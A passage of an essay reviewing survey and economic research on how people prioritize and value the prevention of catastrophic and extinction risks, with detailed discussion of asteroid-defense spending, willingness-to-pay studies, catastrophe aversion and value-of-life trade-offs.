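Both formats ask for the most likely causes of extinction, so even people who consider extinction practically impossible have to name some. Naming climate change therefore doesn't show that a person thinks it has any real chance of killing everyone, or would pay to prevent it for that reason. Political views also affect the answers, with Labour and Liberal Democrat voters more likely than Conservative and Reform voters to mention climate change.

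### Which risks people want the government to reduce

Participants in the 2018 survey also rated how much the government prioritizes preventing extinction and how much it should, from 0 (no resources) to 10 (the number one priority). The medians were 2.5 and 6.2. But as one commenter pointed out, people might also say the government should prioritize education or health care more than it does, since a rating scale lets them ask for more of everything. The same doubt applies to the finding that people want far more resources to go to preventing extinction.

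People's estimates of the probability of extinction were also only weakly related to the priority they gave to preventing it. The correlation was 0.18 for the 100-year estimates, so these estimates accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in priority. Careless or arbitrary estimates would weaken the correlation, so the true relationship could be stronger. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people generally set their priorities by multiplying by the probability or comparing it with a threshold.

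Friedman (2019), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, avoided the problem with rating scales by having people choose between risks. He listed 100 risks to life, including every one that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015 and possible catastrophes such as nuclear war and asteroid collisions. Each of 3,000 Americans saw 60 random pairs. For some pairs they said which risk the federal government should spend more to reduce, and for others which had harmed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to its victims, or which the government had more responsibility to reduce. A risk's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which people chose it.

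People had a good idea of which risks kill the most. The correlation between a risk's score for deaths and the number of people it actually killed (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.82. But they used this knowledge little when setting priorities. In a regression that included several other judgments, a risk that won 20 percentage points more of its comparisons on unfairness won about 8 points more on spending. The same difference on government responsibility predicted about 7 points more on spending, and on harm only about 2. People ranked terrorism 51st for deaths but third for spending, because they considered it exceptionally unfair and especially the government's responsibility.

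The table gives the ranks of some potential catastrophes, with cancer and terrorism for comparison. A rank of 1 is the highest of the 100 risks.

| Risk | Spending priority | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility | Possible harm in a disastrous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 3 | 32 | 3 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Biological terrorism | 14 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
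| Pandemics | 37 | 15 | 19 | 22 |
| Climate change | 38 | 78 | 28 | 61 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 93 | 69 | 97 |
| Asteroid collision | 97 | 94 | 83 | 85 |

Respondents chose nuclear war in 66 percent of its comparisons on spending and asteroid collisions in 21 percent of theirs. If the regression is right, differences in unfairness and responsibility account for about 37 points of that 45-point gap. In a follow-up survey of 500 people, respondents tended to call a risk unfair if someone inflicted it deliberately, if victims couldn't control their exposure or if it caused great pain. They assigned the government more responsibility for risks that affect many citizens and that individuals can't deal with alone. These answers suggest that the public would be more willing to spend on preventing a deliberate catastrophe than an equally likely and equally deadly natural one. Friedman didn't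 test that prediction, since the risks he compared differed in many ways at once.

The study also reveals less about extinction than its list of risks suggests. Nobody told respondents that an asteroid could kill everyone. They ranked an asteroid collision slightly below arthritis for the harm it could do in a particularly disastrous year, so they were probably picturing a small impact or allowing for how unlikely a large one is. The separate question about harm covered only the past year, when neither asteroids nor nuclear war had killed any Americans. The weak link between those answers and spending therefore doesn't show that people would ignore the number of deaths in a clearly described future catastrophe. AI's low rank is also out of date as a measure of public concern.

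Nuclear war ranked first for government responsibility but only 21st for spending. Respondents may have thought that extra money wouldn't make it less likely. Friedman left out judgments of cost-effectiveness because he thought people couldn't separate them from their priorities. This omission matters because doubts about effectiveness could explain both the modest rank of nuclear war and the 30 percent threshold for extinction.

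Probability mattered more in an older study, Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther's *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* (2000), which surveyed 122 experts on risk and 150 other people. How much people wanted action depended largely on how worried they were, which in turn depended on how probable they thought the risks were. Experts gave lower probabilities. The results may differ from Friedman's because the questions differed. Baron and colleagues asked how likely the risks were to affect respondents and others, which is closer to what matters for a future catastrophe than last year's harm. However, a generally anxious person may report high probabilities, a lot of worry and a strong desire for action without the high probabilities causing the desire for action.

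### When people think God will end the world

Nearly a third of Americans surveyed by Matthew Billet and colleagues expected the world to end within their lifetime. In the 2018 survey, only 6 percent thought extinction within 50 years was at least as likely as not. The samples and the questions both differ. Many believers see the end of the world as a passage to a better state and may not think of it as extinction.

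In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet and colleagues developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people and then used it in the main American survey. It measures how near people think the end is, whether they believe humans or a divine force will cause it, how much personal control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. According to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, each participant in the main survey then read about one randomly chosen type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated the risk's severity and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as devoting a massive part of the national budget to it or imposing martial law.

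People who believed the end would have a divine cause, a view most common among evangelical Protestants and Muslims, were less supportive of extreme action. People who thought the end was near were more supportive, and also saw the risks as more severe. Both differences in support remained after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and other traits. Because the survey only observed people's beliefs, it can't show that belief in a divine cause made anyone oppose prevention. We also can't infer much about someone's views on a vaccine program or an asteroid telescope from their opposition to martial law.

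Belief in a divine cause might lower support for at least two reasons. People may think that humans can't stop what God has decided, or they may welcome the end. The second explanation fits the results badly, because people who thought the end would be good were more supportive of extreme action. Petrova reports that the researchers found this puzzling. These people also tolerated more risk, and Billet told the broadcaster DW that believing in a personal role in the apocalypse and a utopia afterward can make global threats less distressing. That explains their tolerance of risk but not their support for extreme action, unless they see fighting the threats as part of their role.

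Other research on religion and the end of humanity also shows mixed effects. In the first two of five studies in *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016), firm believers in an immortal soul were less inclined to reject an article that forecast humanity's end. In the other three, thinking about symbolic immortality, such as living on through one's children or work, made believers more resistant to scientific evidence of that end. For climate change, *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on belief in the end times as mixed, and cites young evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal. If a sense of futility lowers support among people who expect a divine end, telling them that a catastrophe is more likely won't help much. They would need a reason to believe that human action can prevent it.

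## What would people spend on asteroid defense?

People have good reason to think that humans can prevent an asteroid impact. In September 2022, NASA's DART test changed the orbit of a small, harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Yet public opinion on asteroid defense looks contradictory. In Friedman's survey of 100 risks, Americans ranked asteroid collisions near the bottom, both for the harm they could do and for how much the government should spend on them. But in polls about what NASA should do, watching for asteroids ranks at or near the top.

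*Americans' Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,329 American adults. Sixty percent said that monitoring asteroids and other objects that could hit Earth should be a top priority for NASA, 30 percent called it important but a lower priority, and 9 percent said it was not too important or should not be done. Pew had asked the same question in 2018. The table gives the share who called each task a top priority.

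| Task for NASA | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor asteroids that could hit Earth | 62% | 60% |
| Monitor Earth's climate system | 63% | 50% |
| Conduct basic research on space | 47% | 40% |
| Search for life and habitable planets | 31% | 16% |
| Send astronauts to the moon | 13% | 12% |
| Send astronauts to Mars | 18% | 11% |

Asteroids moved into first place because the share of people calling climate monitoring a top priority fell by 13 points, while the share for asteroids fell by only two. SpacePolicyOnline's *Pew Poll* (2023) suggests that DART was part of the reason, but that seems unlikely given that support for asteroids fell. Climate monitoring also divides the parties more than asteroids do. About 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans called it a top priority, compared with 64 and 57 percent for asteroids.

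Most of the apparent contradiction arises because the two surveys had people compare different things. Friedman's respondents compared asteroids with cancer and terrorism, while Pew's compared them with other things NASA might do, most of which don't protect anyone. A person can consistently rank looking for asteroids above sending people to Mars and below fighting cancer. Pew also let people call every task a top priority and didn't mention costs in the question.

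NASA's budget doesn't follow the public's ranking. For fiscal year 2023, the agency requested $138 million for planetary defense, which involves finding dangerous asteroids and preparing to deflect them. That was about 0.5 percent of NASA's total budget of $25.4 billion, or roughly 40 cents per American. Congress has sometimes provided more than NASA requested. According to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*, NEO Surveyor, a planned space telescope for finding asteroids, needed $170 million for 2023. NASA asked for $40 million, and Congress provided $90 million.

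### Dividing a disaster budget

The most detailed survey on the subject is from Cornell University. In *Popular Impact*, Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,997 people in the United States and Britain through two online survey platforms, and their tables cover 2,971 of them. Respondents divided an imaginary disaster budget among several hazards and gave planetary defense an average of about 10.5 percent. When they divided the budget again at the end of the survey, planetary defense gained about 3 percentage points, mostly taken from infectious diseases.

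A 10 percent share of an imaginary budget does not measure willingness to pay, however generous it sounds for such a rare danger. The money didn't belong to the respondents, so giving more to asteroids cost them nothing. The budget also had no size in dollars. A 10.5 percent share would be $105 million of a $1 billion budget, which is less than NASA requested for 2023, but over $5 billion of a $50 billion budget. Respondents with no strong views may also have just split the money evenly, which would give each hazard on a list of ten 10 percent.

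The same people were much more cautious when the researchers asked directly about funding for planetary defense. Fifty-three percent would keep it at its present level, 35 percent would increase it and 12 percent would cut it. Only 5 percent wanted a large increase. Americans were more likely than Britons to want an increase (40 versus 30 percent). Some respondents may have chosen the present level because they didn't know what it was, but these answers are hard to read as a demand for a far larger program.

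Melamed and colleagues interpret the 3-point rise as a sign that information increases support, though they acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison can't show what caused it. They also suggest that respondents took money from infectious diseases because they thought the COVID-19 pandemic was over, but that wouldn't explain why their answers changed between the start and end of the survey. A simpler explanation is that people who have just answered many questions about asteroids can guess what interests the researchers and answer accordingly. A comparison group that read about volcanoes instead would help settle the question.

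### Does the perceived chance of an impact matter?

Respondents also estimated the chance of an asteroid impact in their lifetime, from options ranging from less than 1 percent to more than 75 percent. The researchers consider the lowest option accurate, but over half of respondents chose a higher one. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) gives annual odds of about 1 in 20,000 for an impact that causes mass casualties in one area and 1 in 700,000 for one that might cause civilization to collapse. Over 80 years, these come to about 0.4 percent and 0.01 percent. Some respondents may have been thinking of smaller events, such as the 2013 fireball over Russia, so a higher answer was not necessarily wrong.

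People who gave higher probability estimates wanted more spending. After controlling for age, politics and other characteristics, Melamed and colleagues found that each step up the probability scale was associated with about 0.08 points more support for funding, on a scale from 1 to 5. With each step, the share of the budget that people gave to planetary defense also rose by about half a percentage point more between the first and second budgets.

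Support rises with perceived probability, but only weakly. Moving from the lowest probability option to the highest means at least a 75-fold increase in the estimate, yet predicted support rises by less than half a point on a five-point scale. That scale is too narrow to capture a proportional response, so the result is at most evidence of weak scope sensitivity and doesn't test for strong sensitivity.

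The link between the perceived chance of an impact and support for funding is also only a correlation. Nobody gave different respondents different probabilities to see whether their support differed. Someone who finds asteroids exciting might overestimate the danger and also want more money for telescopes, without one causing the other. Men gave lower probabilities than women but supported more funding. Wanting space to be a higher national priority predicted support for planetary defense much better than the perceived chance of an impact did.

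### What kind of mission people support

Each respondent then rated three imaginary missions to deflect an asteroid, again from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly varied whether the country acted alone or with others, whether it launched early or late, and whether it used a nuclear explosive or a kinetic impactor (a spacecraft that rams the asteroid, as DART did).

An early, international mission with a kinetic impactor had a predicted rating of 3.99. Acting alone lowered the rating by 0.56, launching late by 0.59 and using a nuclear explosive by 0.65. A mission with one of these disliked features would still rate between 3.3 and 3.4, above the neutral midpoint of 3. Two would push the rating below the midpoint, and all three would lower it to about 2.2. These estimates contradict Melamed and colleagues' own conclusion that a mission needs all three favored features to keep public support.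 The mistake probably comes from looking at averages. Nuclear missions averaged about 2.8, but roughly half of them were also unilateral and half also launched late.

Launching early means acting before astronomers are sure the asteroid will hit, so the mission could turn out to be a waste of money. People who prefer an early launch seem willing to accept that risk, at least when they aren't paying, although launching early also leaves time for a second attempt if the first one fails. The experiment did not vary the chance of success, so we can't learn from it whether people would give less support to a mission that halves the danger than to one that removes it.

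Opposition to nuclear explosives may depend on the alternatives. *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on organizers' and participants' recollections of day-long forums that NASA and a network of universities and science museums held in Phoenix and Boston in November 2014. In one exercise, an asteroid that could kill millions was heading for Earth, and there was little time to act. Most groups reluctantly settled on possibly detonating a nuclear device. The Cornell respondents, however, could favor a method that NASA had successfully tested five months before their survey.

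Forum participants also preferred, by 3 to 1, that NASA collect a boulder from a large asteroid rather than capture a very small asteroid whole, mainly because the first option would teach more about planetary defense. One participant in Phoenix recalled that every table wanted NASA, not a private company, to do the job. The organizers recruited a demographically varied group, paid each person $100 and tried to limit the number with ties to the space community. But NASA was a partner in the project, and its staff attended. The participants had also spent a day immersed in the subject, starting with a planetarium show.

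The Cornell survey also tested whether people support planetary defense for its side benefits. Some respondents read a neutral description, while others read that planetary defense would help the economy, strengthen national security or assert international leadership. Another group read that the money could go to other programs instead.

In a simple comparison of the randomly assigned groups, none of these messages changed average support by more than about 0.1 points. Only the leadership message had a clear effect, and it lowered support. Melamed and colleagues emphasize a different analysis, in which the economic and security messages raised support by 0.14 and 0.09 points. That analysis controls for answers the messages might have influenced, such as whether the country's reputation would suffer without more investment, so the simple comparison is more reliable. The reminder that money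 could go elsewhere lowered support by only 0.08 points, which could be due to chance. But it didn't name a program that would lose money or ask anyone to pay a tax.

No one seems to have published a contingent valuation study of asteroid defense, but the standard theory of willingness to pay gives a rough estimate. Suppose an American faces a 1 in 700,000 chance each year of dying in a civilization-ending impact, and values her own safety at the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per statistical life. She should be willing to pay about $20 a year to remove the danger, or $10 to halve it. Real people might offer more than $20 out of concern for everyone else, or nothing because they treat a 1 in 700,000 chance as zero. The US spent about $300 million on asteroid defense in 2025, less than $1 per person.

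### What the calculations recommend

Researchers have also calculated what asteroid defense should be worth without using survey answers. Posner, the judge who wrote about tiny risks, proposed spending the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability, according to Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*. The British astronomer Martin Rees used the same reasoning to say that reducing asteroid risk was worth $1 billion a year. That figure assumes an impact every few million years that kills a billion people, a value of several million dollars per life, and a recovery that costs ten years of world output, according to Boslough (2019) in *Uncertainty and Risk*.

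To see how this produces $1 billion, take one impact every 4 million years and $3 million per life. A billion deaths then cost $3,000 trillion. World output of about $100 trillion a year, lost for ten years, adds $1,000 trillion. Spreading the total over the interval between impacts gives:

$$\frac{\$3{,}000\text{ trillion} + \$1{,}000\text{ trillion}}{4\text{ million years}} = \$1\text{ billion per year}$$

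But this is the value of removing the risk completely, and a measure that only reduces the risk is worth less. Posner's rule therefore gives an upper limit on sensible spending rather than a recommended budget.

Gerrard and Barber (1997) gave a much higher range, $16 billion to $32 billion a year, in *Asteroids and Comets*, and Jason Matheny later used it in his 2007 work on reducing the risk of human extinction. Figures NASA published in 1992 give about the same range. NASA put the chance of an impact by an object at least a kilometer wide at 1 in 5,000 per century, and thought such an impact could kill a quarter of humanity, or about 1.9 billion people. That implies 380,000 expected deaths per century, or 3,800 a year. Valuing each life at $4.2 million to $8.4 million gives $16 billion to $32 billion a year.

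Those inputs are now out of date. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) reports that astronomers have tracked over 95 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide, and that the estimated chance of an asteroid that size hitting Earth in the next century has fallen to about 1 in 120,000. The estimate fell because the search showed that nearly all the large asteroids are going to miss. The same arithmetic now gives about 160 expected deaths a year, worth $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion.

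Newberry also estimates what the search cost per life saved. He assumes that astronomers spent $600 million, and that finding an asteroid in advance would give humanity a 1 in 20 chance of avoiding the deaths:

$$\frac{\$600\text{ million}}{\frac{1}{5{,}000} \times 1.9\text{ billion} \times \frac{1}{20}} \approx \$31{,}600$$

The 1 in 20 chance is a placeholder he chose before DART. With a 1 in 2 chance, the cost would fall to about $3,200 per life.

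His estimate for finding the remaining large asteroids is less consistent. He assumes that another $1.2 billion could reduce expected deaths to nearly zero, which gives about $75,000 per life. But finding an asteroid doesn't stop it. If detection again gives only a 1 in 20 chance of avoiding the deaths, the cost is about $1.5 million per life. The search is still worth funding if a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, but by a much smaller margin.

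Newberry's results vary far more when he includes extinction. He assumes that an asteroid at least 10 kilometers wide has a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity, while AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* says it would probably do so. If humanity stays on Earth and its future contains 100 trillion lives, the past search cost about $18,000 per life saved by Newberry's figures. Raising the chance of extinction to 50 percent lowers that to $360. If humanity spreads through the solar system instead, each dollar saves over 500 million future lives. The result depends almost entirely on how many people will live in the future and whether they count. Most participants in the experiments by Schubert and colleagues gave the future too little weight to find extinction uniquely bad.

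The case for asteroid telescopes doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, however. In *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, Palley, Jose and colleagues built a decision tree with over 200 branches for factors such as an asteroid's size, where it lands and how much warning people get. They found that asteroids of 140 meters or less, which could destroy a city but not humanity, pose a greater combined threat than those of 500 meters or more. This is because the smaller asteroids are far more common and astronomers have found very few of them.

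In Darden School of Business' *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection*, the model implies that the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, with an estimated cost of $700 million, is worthwhile if a life is worth more than $1.18 million. Adding NEO Surveyor, for another $800 million, is worthwhile if a life is worth more than $3 million. American agencies value a life at far more than either threshold, so even someone who thinks extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive has good reason to pay for both telescopes.

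### What actual spending implies

Chevalier works backward from what the United States has actually spent to the value of life that would explain it. She starts with the 1 in 700,000 annual chance of an impact that ends civilization. She adds the 1 in 20,000 chance of a smaller impact, multiplied by the country's share of the Earth's surface, about 2 percent. The total is about 2.4 in a million per year. She guesses that American efforts have halved it, which lowers the risk over ten years by 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that means about 4,100 fewer expected deaths. Dividing a generous cost estimate of $3 billion by this number gives about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones.

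The calculation treats an asteroid that destroys one city as if it killed every American. Without the smaller impacts, the reduction in risk saves about 2,400 expected lives, and the implied value per life rises to about $1.2 million. The calculation also counts only ten years of benefits, which makes the implied value too high if the protection lasts longer. The guess that the risk has halved affects the result more than either of these choices, and nobody knows how accurate it is. Even so, spending so little makes sense only if the government values American lives at well below its usual figure.

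Low government spending doesn't show that the public values protection this little. Chevalier suggests that people may see extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that they may struggle to judge tiny probabilities and so put little pressure on politicians. Countries can also free ride on one another's spending, and a government that counts only its own citizens' lives will spend less than would be best for the world as a whole.

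Government spending often has little to do with expected deaths. Around 2000, the United States spent about $6 billion a year on cleaning up hazardous waste sites and $3 million on detecting asteroids and comets (Gerrard 2000, *Risks of Hazardous Waste Sites versus Asteroid and Comet Impacts*). Gerrard notes that experts thought the sites' current health risks were quite small, and that the main justification for the cleanup was to protect hypothetical future residents. So the government was willing to spend heavily on people who might not exist yet. Friedman's finding that people give priority to risks they consider unfair may help explain the difference, because companies had dumped the waste and nobody is to blame for an asteroid.

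## What would people pay to avert other catastrophes, and does the number of deaths matter?

No one seems to have surveyed what people would pay for asteroid defense, but economists have asked about protection from epidemics. *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases* (Himmler, van Exel and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey from early 2018 of 3,140 people aged 18 to 65 in Britain, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands. Respondents read about an international system that could help contain outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola, SARS, bird flu and salmonella. A monthly tax on every adult would fund it. The average willingness to pay was €21.80 per household per month, but the median was €10.

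The mean is more than twice the median because a minority offered very large sums. The mean would be even higher if the researchers had not excluded 121 people who offered more than 5 percent of their household income, or about €100 a month on average. A cost-benefit analysis needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of households gives the total value of the system. The median better predicts how people would vote, because about half of respondents would accept a flat tax of €10, while a tax of €21.80 would cost most of them more than they think the system is worth.

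About 15 percent of respondents offered nothing. The researchers also excluded two thirds of this group as protesters, most of whom said this was a task for the government. They may have meant that the money should come from existing taxes. Counting them as willing to pay nothing would lower the mean to about €19.60.

Ten euros a month is €120 a year, far more than the less than $1 per person that the United States spends on asteroid defense. But the researchers didn't say how many illnesses or deaths the system would prevent, because they wanted to include the value of feeling safer. One respondent may have imagined a system that stops a deadly pandemic, and another a system that prevents some food poisoning. So we can't work out what respondents would pay per life saved, or whether they would pay less for a system that worked half as well.

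The amounts people offered also seem to reflect their opinions of the system only loosely. About a quarter of respondents with home contents insurance said the warning system was worth more to them than their insurance. Of those who also gave their premium, only 57 percent offered more for the system than they paid for the insurance.

### Does a shared risk seem smaller?

An epidemic threatens many people at once, and people may pay less to avoid a loss that others would suffer too. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2026) tested this with 91 people, mostly students, at a university in Rome. Each participant had €20 and faced a 5 percent chance of losing it all. Participants stated the most they would pay to eliminate that risk, both when each person had a separate random draw and when a single draw decided for everyone.

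Participants stated the most they would pay, in real money. The researchers then drew a random price between €0 and €20, and anyone whose limit was above it paid that price and kept the rest. This gave people no reason to misstate their limits. On average, participants offered €2.21 to avoid the individual risk and €1.92, or 13 percent less, to avoid the shared one. Both amounts are about twice the expected loss of €1.

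The payment protected only the person who made it, even when the risk was shared, so free riding can't explain the difference, though it might in surveys about road safety. People may mind a loss less when everyone around them has lost too. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of research on large disasters, describes a similar result from Friedl and colleagues, who found in 2014 that people would pay more to insure against independent losses than against losses that hit everyone together.

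Still, losing €20 along with one's classmates is a poor model of dying along with everyone else. Someone who loves her children would probably find her own death worse if they died too.

Manghi and Di Cagno also asked participants how much of an imaginary €100,000 they would give to eliminate the risk of a fatal illness or of nuclear war. The average was about €54,500 for the illness and €41,700 for nuclear war. The researchers treat this gap as further evidence of a shared burden effect, but the two risks differ in much more than who shares them. For example, participants may have thought they were more likely to die of an illness than in a nuclear war.

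The same study introduced an index of how strongly a person reacts to rare, large losses. Participants considered imaginary gambles with a 5 percent chance of winning or losing up to €10,000, and said which certain gain or loss would be equivalent. From the answers, the researchers estimated the weight *w* that each person gives to a 5 percent chance, and the person's loss aversion λ, which is how much more strongly they feel a loss than an equal gain. The weight of a 5 percent chance of losing *x* euros is then

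$$w(0.05) \times \lambda x^{\beta}$$

where β is slightly below 1 for most people, meaning that each extra euro lost matters slightly less. The index averages this over several sizes of loss. On average, participants treated a 5 percent chance as if it were 16 percent and felt losses twice as strongly as gains. For someone with both of these values, a 5 percent chance of losing €10,000 weighs about as much as a certain gain of €3,000.

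It is unclear how well the index captures worry about real catastrophes. The paper's regressions imply correlations of only 0.15 to 0.28 between the index and participants' ratings of four dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war. Another table gives correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 for the same ratings, so at least one set must be wrong. Manghi and Di Cagno suggest that sharing a risk reduces loss aversion, but participants' loss aversion did not predict how much less they would pay when the risk was shared.

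### One disaster or many separate deaths

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagined three environmental problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50 percent chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in every case. Sunstein would prioritize the first problem because he thinks losing two thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He worried that governments might address it last.

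Rheinberger and Treich would call Sunstein's preference "catastrophe aversion". When two risks have the same expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse person prefers the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out, while a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the other. Their review lists 19 results from surveys about life-and-death choices, of which 13 show acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

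Jones-Lee and Loomes tested this most directly by asking 222 people in London about safety on the Underground. Only 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. Over 70 percent chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have lowered the expected number of deaths by 10 percent.

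Some of the other results are weak evidence of how people feel about disasters. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders at risk from a disease and a limited supply of serum. Equal doses would leave each person with a 10 percent risk of death. Giving all the serum to half of the islanders would leave them with a 5 percent risk and the others with 15 percent. All but one of 53 participants preferred equal doses. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the death toll more variable, but they raise its standard deviation only from 2.96 to 3.00 deaths. The participants were surely choosing what seemed fair, and they gave nearly identical answers when the researchers asked which option was fairer.

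People's choices also depend on whether a question mentions deaths or lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the descriptions mentioned lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they mentioned deaths instead, 78 percent preferred the gamble. Druckman later used descriptions that mentioned both, and 43 percent chose the certain option.

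Catastrophe aversion may also depend on the type of disaster. Itaoka and colleagues found it in choices about nuclear accidents, where respondents focused on how many people an accident would kill rather than how unlikely it was. Rheinberger found the opposite, catastrophe acceptance, in choices about road accidents. His respondents said the authorities should be held accountable for repeated small accidents, but considered rare large ones random. If people see a possible pandemic or AI disaster as the result of somebody's recklessness, their answers might be closer to those about nuclear accidents.

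Rheinberger estimated that the badness of a road accident is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.84, so an accident that kills six people is as bad as about 4.5 separate deaths. If the same formula applied to all of humanity, the deaths of eight billion people would be only as bad as 210 million separate deaths. That is a wild extrapolation from accidents with a few deaths, but it shows how a slight insensitivity to the number of deaths could have a large effect at greater scales. But the formula would make little difference to Parfit's comparison. The first 80 percent of deaths would account for 83 percent of the badness of everyone's death, instead of 80 percent.

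The studies in the review make it likely that people give less priority to a small chance of a huge disaster than to a steady loss of life with the same expected deaths. But most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and even the largest toll, 200 million, would leave billions of survivors. The results therefore don't show whether people would make an exception for a disaster that kills everyone.

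### Losing track of very large numbers

People may also fail to notice how much large numbers differ. Rheinberger and Treich describe a study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in which people cared little about how many lives a program saved when many more were at risk. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies in which people had trouble comparing government programs that cost millions with others that cost billions. When the researchers expressed the costs in thousands or less, participants ranked them more accurately and responded more to the ratios between them. Scaling the costs down also changed which programs participants chose to fund.

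A common theory is that people perceive numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase feels equally large. Going from a million to a billion would feel like going from a thousand to a million. Gretchen Chapman, one of the researchers, told Carnegie Mellon University that the results suggest an even more curved scale, on which differences between very large numbers feel smaller still.

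*Too Big to Comprehend?* (2019) describes an experiment in which support for government spending was about the same whether it cost $718 million or $718 billion. Support varied with the cost when the researchers presented it in a different format. For the United States, these totals are about $2 and $2,100 per person, which makes the difference easier to see.

This makes it risky to infer much from people's views on a "$10 billion program" to prevent extinction, since they might have said the same about $10 million. Similarly, eighty million and eight billion deaths may sound about equally terrible, while "one person in a hundred" and "everyone" clearly differ. Describing catastrophes as fractions of humanity might therefore make people more sensitive to their size, but the experiments on budgets didn't test this.

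### Choosing for the whole country

Economists usually value a regulation by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the number of deaths the regulation would prevent. Finkel and Johnson (2018), in *The Limits of Self-Interest*, object that a person's willingness to pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying doesn't establish what the country should pay to save 1,000 people. They think a national program also appeals to "shared purpose", which includes altruism and the wish to achieve something together.

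They therefore asked 744 Americans to make national trade-offs in a 2012 online survey. Half said how much a regulation could cost if it would save 1,000 lives. The other half said how many lives a regulation would have to save if it would cost $1 billion. The regulation concerned either car crashes or a carcinogen in drinking water.

Respondents gave one value at which they would definitely support the regulation and another at which they would definitely oppose it, and the researchers estimated their tipping point as the geometric mean of the two. For example, if someone would definitely pay $1 billion to save 1,000 lives but definitely not $9 billion, their estimated tipping point is $3 billion, or $3 million per life.

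The table shows the implied value of saving one life, depending on which extreme answers the researchers removed.

| Answers removed | Mean | Median | Median when the cost was fixed | Median when the lives were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $31.5 million | $343,000 | $830,000 | $55,000 |
| Below $100 or above $1 billion | $18.4 million | $632,000 | $816,000 | $329,000 |
| Top and bottom 1% | $16.1 million | $316,000 | $766,000 | $69,000 |
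| Top and bottom 5% | $5.5 million | $316,000 | $625,000 | $90,000 |

The means are on both sides of the roughly $9 million that many US agencies were using, but all the medians are far below it. A typical respondent would therefore reject many regulations that an agency would consider worthwhile. The form of the question also mattered, as the median in the full sample was 15 times higher when respondents started from a fixed cost of $1 billion than when they named one themselves. Finkel and Johnson suggest that the $1 billion may have seemed already committed, while people who had to name a cost were reluctant to spend so much.

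The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of shared purpose from the effects of their unusual question format, which changed the scale, let people type any number and asked for two limits. Their method may also count some benefits twice if respondents care about other people's overall welfare and not just their safety. But people with lower incomes gave slightly higher values per life, whereas in most studies of personal risk they give lower ones. This fits the idea that people answered as citizens and not as consumers.

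In *Information effects on lay tradeoffs between national regulatory costs and benefits*, Johnson and Finkel tried to make the numbers easier to grasp. They told 356 respondents, for example, that $1 billion a year is about $3 per American, or just under a penny per gallon of gasoline. Among those who named a cost for saving 100 lives, the mean value per life rose from $4.5 million to $13.8 million after they read this information.

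Those means exclude most of the answers. The researchers removed inattentive respondents, values below $10,000 or above $1 billion per life, and then the top and bottom 5 percent of what remained. This left only 33 of 162 answers before the information and 50 of 168 afterward. The median of the remaining answers stayed at about $225,000. Without exclusions, the median was $6 per life before the information and $4 afterward. Those medians imply that half of Americans would refuse to spend $1,000 to save 100 people, which is hard to believe. In a second study, people who gave implausible values most often attributed them to inattention, strong attitudes about regulation, or trouble turning their views into numbers.

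### Basing policy on the value of ordinary safety

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose that governments treat catastrophes like any other danger in a cost-benefit analysis, using what citizens would pay to lower their own risk of death. Finkel and Johnson consider this measure too narrow. Shulman and Thornley argue that a case based on future generations would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They say a democratic government could not adopt it, because most people care too little about whether future generations exist to accept such sacrifices.

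Their case starts with estimates of the danger. Shulman and Thornley count disasters that kill at least five billion people, and mostly use figures from the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is

$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 17\%$$

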